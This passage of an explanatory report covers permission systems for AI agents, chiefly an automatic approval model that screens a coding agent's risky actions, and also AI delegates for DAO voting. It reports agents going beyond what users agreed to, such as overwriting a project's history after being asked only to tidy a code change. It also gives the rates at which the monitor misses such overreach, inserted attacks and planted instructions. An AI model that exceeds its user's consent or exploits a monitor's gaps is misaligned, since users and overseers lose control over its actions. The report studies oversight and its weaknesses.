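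If Ana refused 17% of dangerous requests when fresh and 5% when tired, tiredness would raise the average number she let through from 83 to 95 in every 100. More frequent requests could therefore make her less safe by tiring her, even though each one gives her another chance to say no.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checks. This evidence is weaker because a language model graded the harm, and users who chose different settings may have been doing different kinds of work.

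### Automatic approval

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began to replace most permission requests in Claude Code with *auto mode*, in which a second language model decides whether each risky action may go ahead. In late October it extended this default to most of its apps for individuals and small teams. Auto mode works in these steps:

1. Fixed rules allow actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files or editing them within the project.
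2. For everything else, the second model looks at what the user has written and at the actions the agent has requested. It gives a quick answer and errs on the side of blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same material again at greater length.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program asks the user to take over.

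The second model doesn't see the agent's explanations or the text its tools return, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action, and an instruction planted on a web page can't reach it directly. It is supposed never to approve a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Users who want to take those actions must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Adding the longer look to the quick check reduces needless interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the full process only 0.4%. But the full process missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

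In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the model treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Ana could have the same problem if she told T to "sort out the hotel" and an automatic approver treated this as permission to pay for a non-refundable room. A written grant that listed the allowed actions would leave less to interpretation.

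Auto mode did much better than people against the dangerous commands from the study of testers, blocking 937 of 1,053. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then attacked it with dangerous actions inserted into records of real coding work. After Anthropic made improvements, the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent with planted instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. That result is little evidence of how well auto mode itself works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even with the checks switched off.

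Anthropic sells the product it tested and commissioned the outside tests. It says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of important systems. The comparison with the testers shows only that auto mode works better than the kind of review tired people give.

### Predicting what a user would decide

An automatic approver could instead try to predict each user's own decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked people to imagine training a personal assistant. It gave them short scenarios in which the assistant needed data for a task, and looked for the factors that influenced whether they allowed access. An approver could then use those factors to decide on a user's behalf.

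Other designs combine predictions with fixed rules. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Janus, which first applies a user's standing rules. It passes anything the rules don't approve to an assistant, which can ask the user. In another system, users decide in advance which consequences to allow, which to refuse and which they want to be asked about. For example, Ana could allow any refundable booking and ask T to check with her before making any other booking.

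Agreement with users is not enough to judge such systems by. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, so a program that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time and prevent nothing. In the test with dangerous commands, auto mode agreed with the testers in only 247 of 1,053 cases, mostly because it refused 800 commands they had approved.

The goal should therefore be to predict what the user would decide after careful review. Scenarios may come closer to this than a record of hurried clicks because participants have time to think, but they face no consequences for choosing badly. Users' decisions about whole plans might be a better source, since they come from real work and users evidently read the plans.

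### AI systems as voters' advisers and delegates

There is much less evidence on AI systems that represent voters. A language model could help Ana choose a delegate, or it could vote in her place.

Messias and Ide aim to recommend delegates who share a DAO member's interests, much as the German website Wahl-O-Mat matches voters with political parties. They used language models to extract topics and opinions from 15,259 posts by 391 accounts in DAO discussion forums, then grouped the accounts by main interest, such as finance or governance rules.

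Messias and Ide conclude that members' delegations often don't match their interests, but the main text gives no rate. The sample also leaves out most members. They could confidently link only 445 of the 86,445 delegates listed on Tally to a forum account, and people who post in forums are probably unusually engaged. The grouping needs checking too, since the paper describes five groups but the sizes it gives for four of them already add up to 391.

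Messias and Ide cite work by Shah and colleagues as an example of AI systems that vote. In that work, artificial delegates stood in for absent members over a series of decisions, which improved several measures of fairness and made influence more equal. These measures describe the electorate as a whole, so artificial delegates could give every group its fair share of influence and still cast a vote that Ana would have opposed.

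Measuring agreement with Ana herself would have the same problem as predicting permissions. MakerDAO's delegates voted yes 82% of the time, so a model that always voted yes would agree with them on about four votes in five. A better test would focus on proposals that divided the members.

LiquidFeedback's existing limits on delegation would suit such a test, though no source proposes it. Ana could delegate only transport issues to the model and still vote on some of them herself. The software could then compare her votes with those the model would have cast. But members who seldom vote, and so most need a stand-in, would provide the fewest votes for checking the model.
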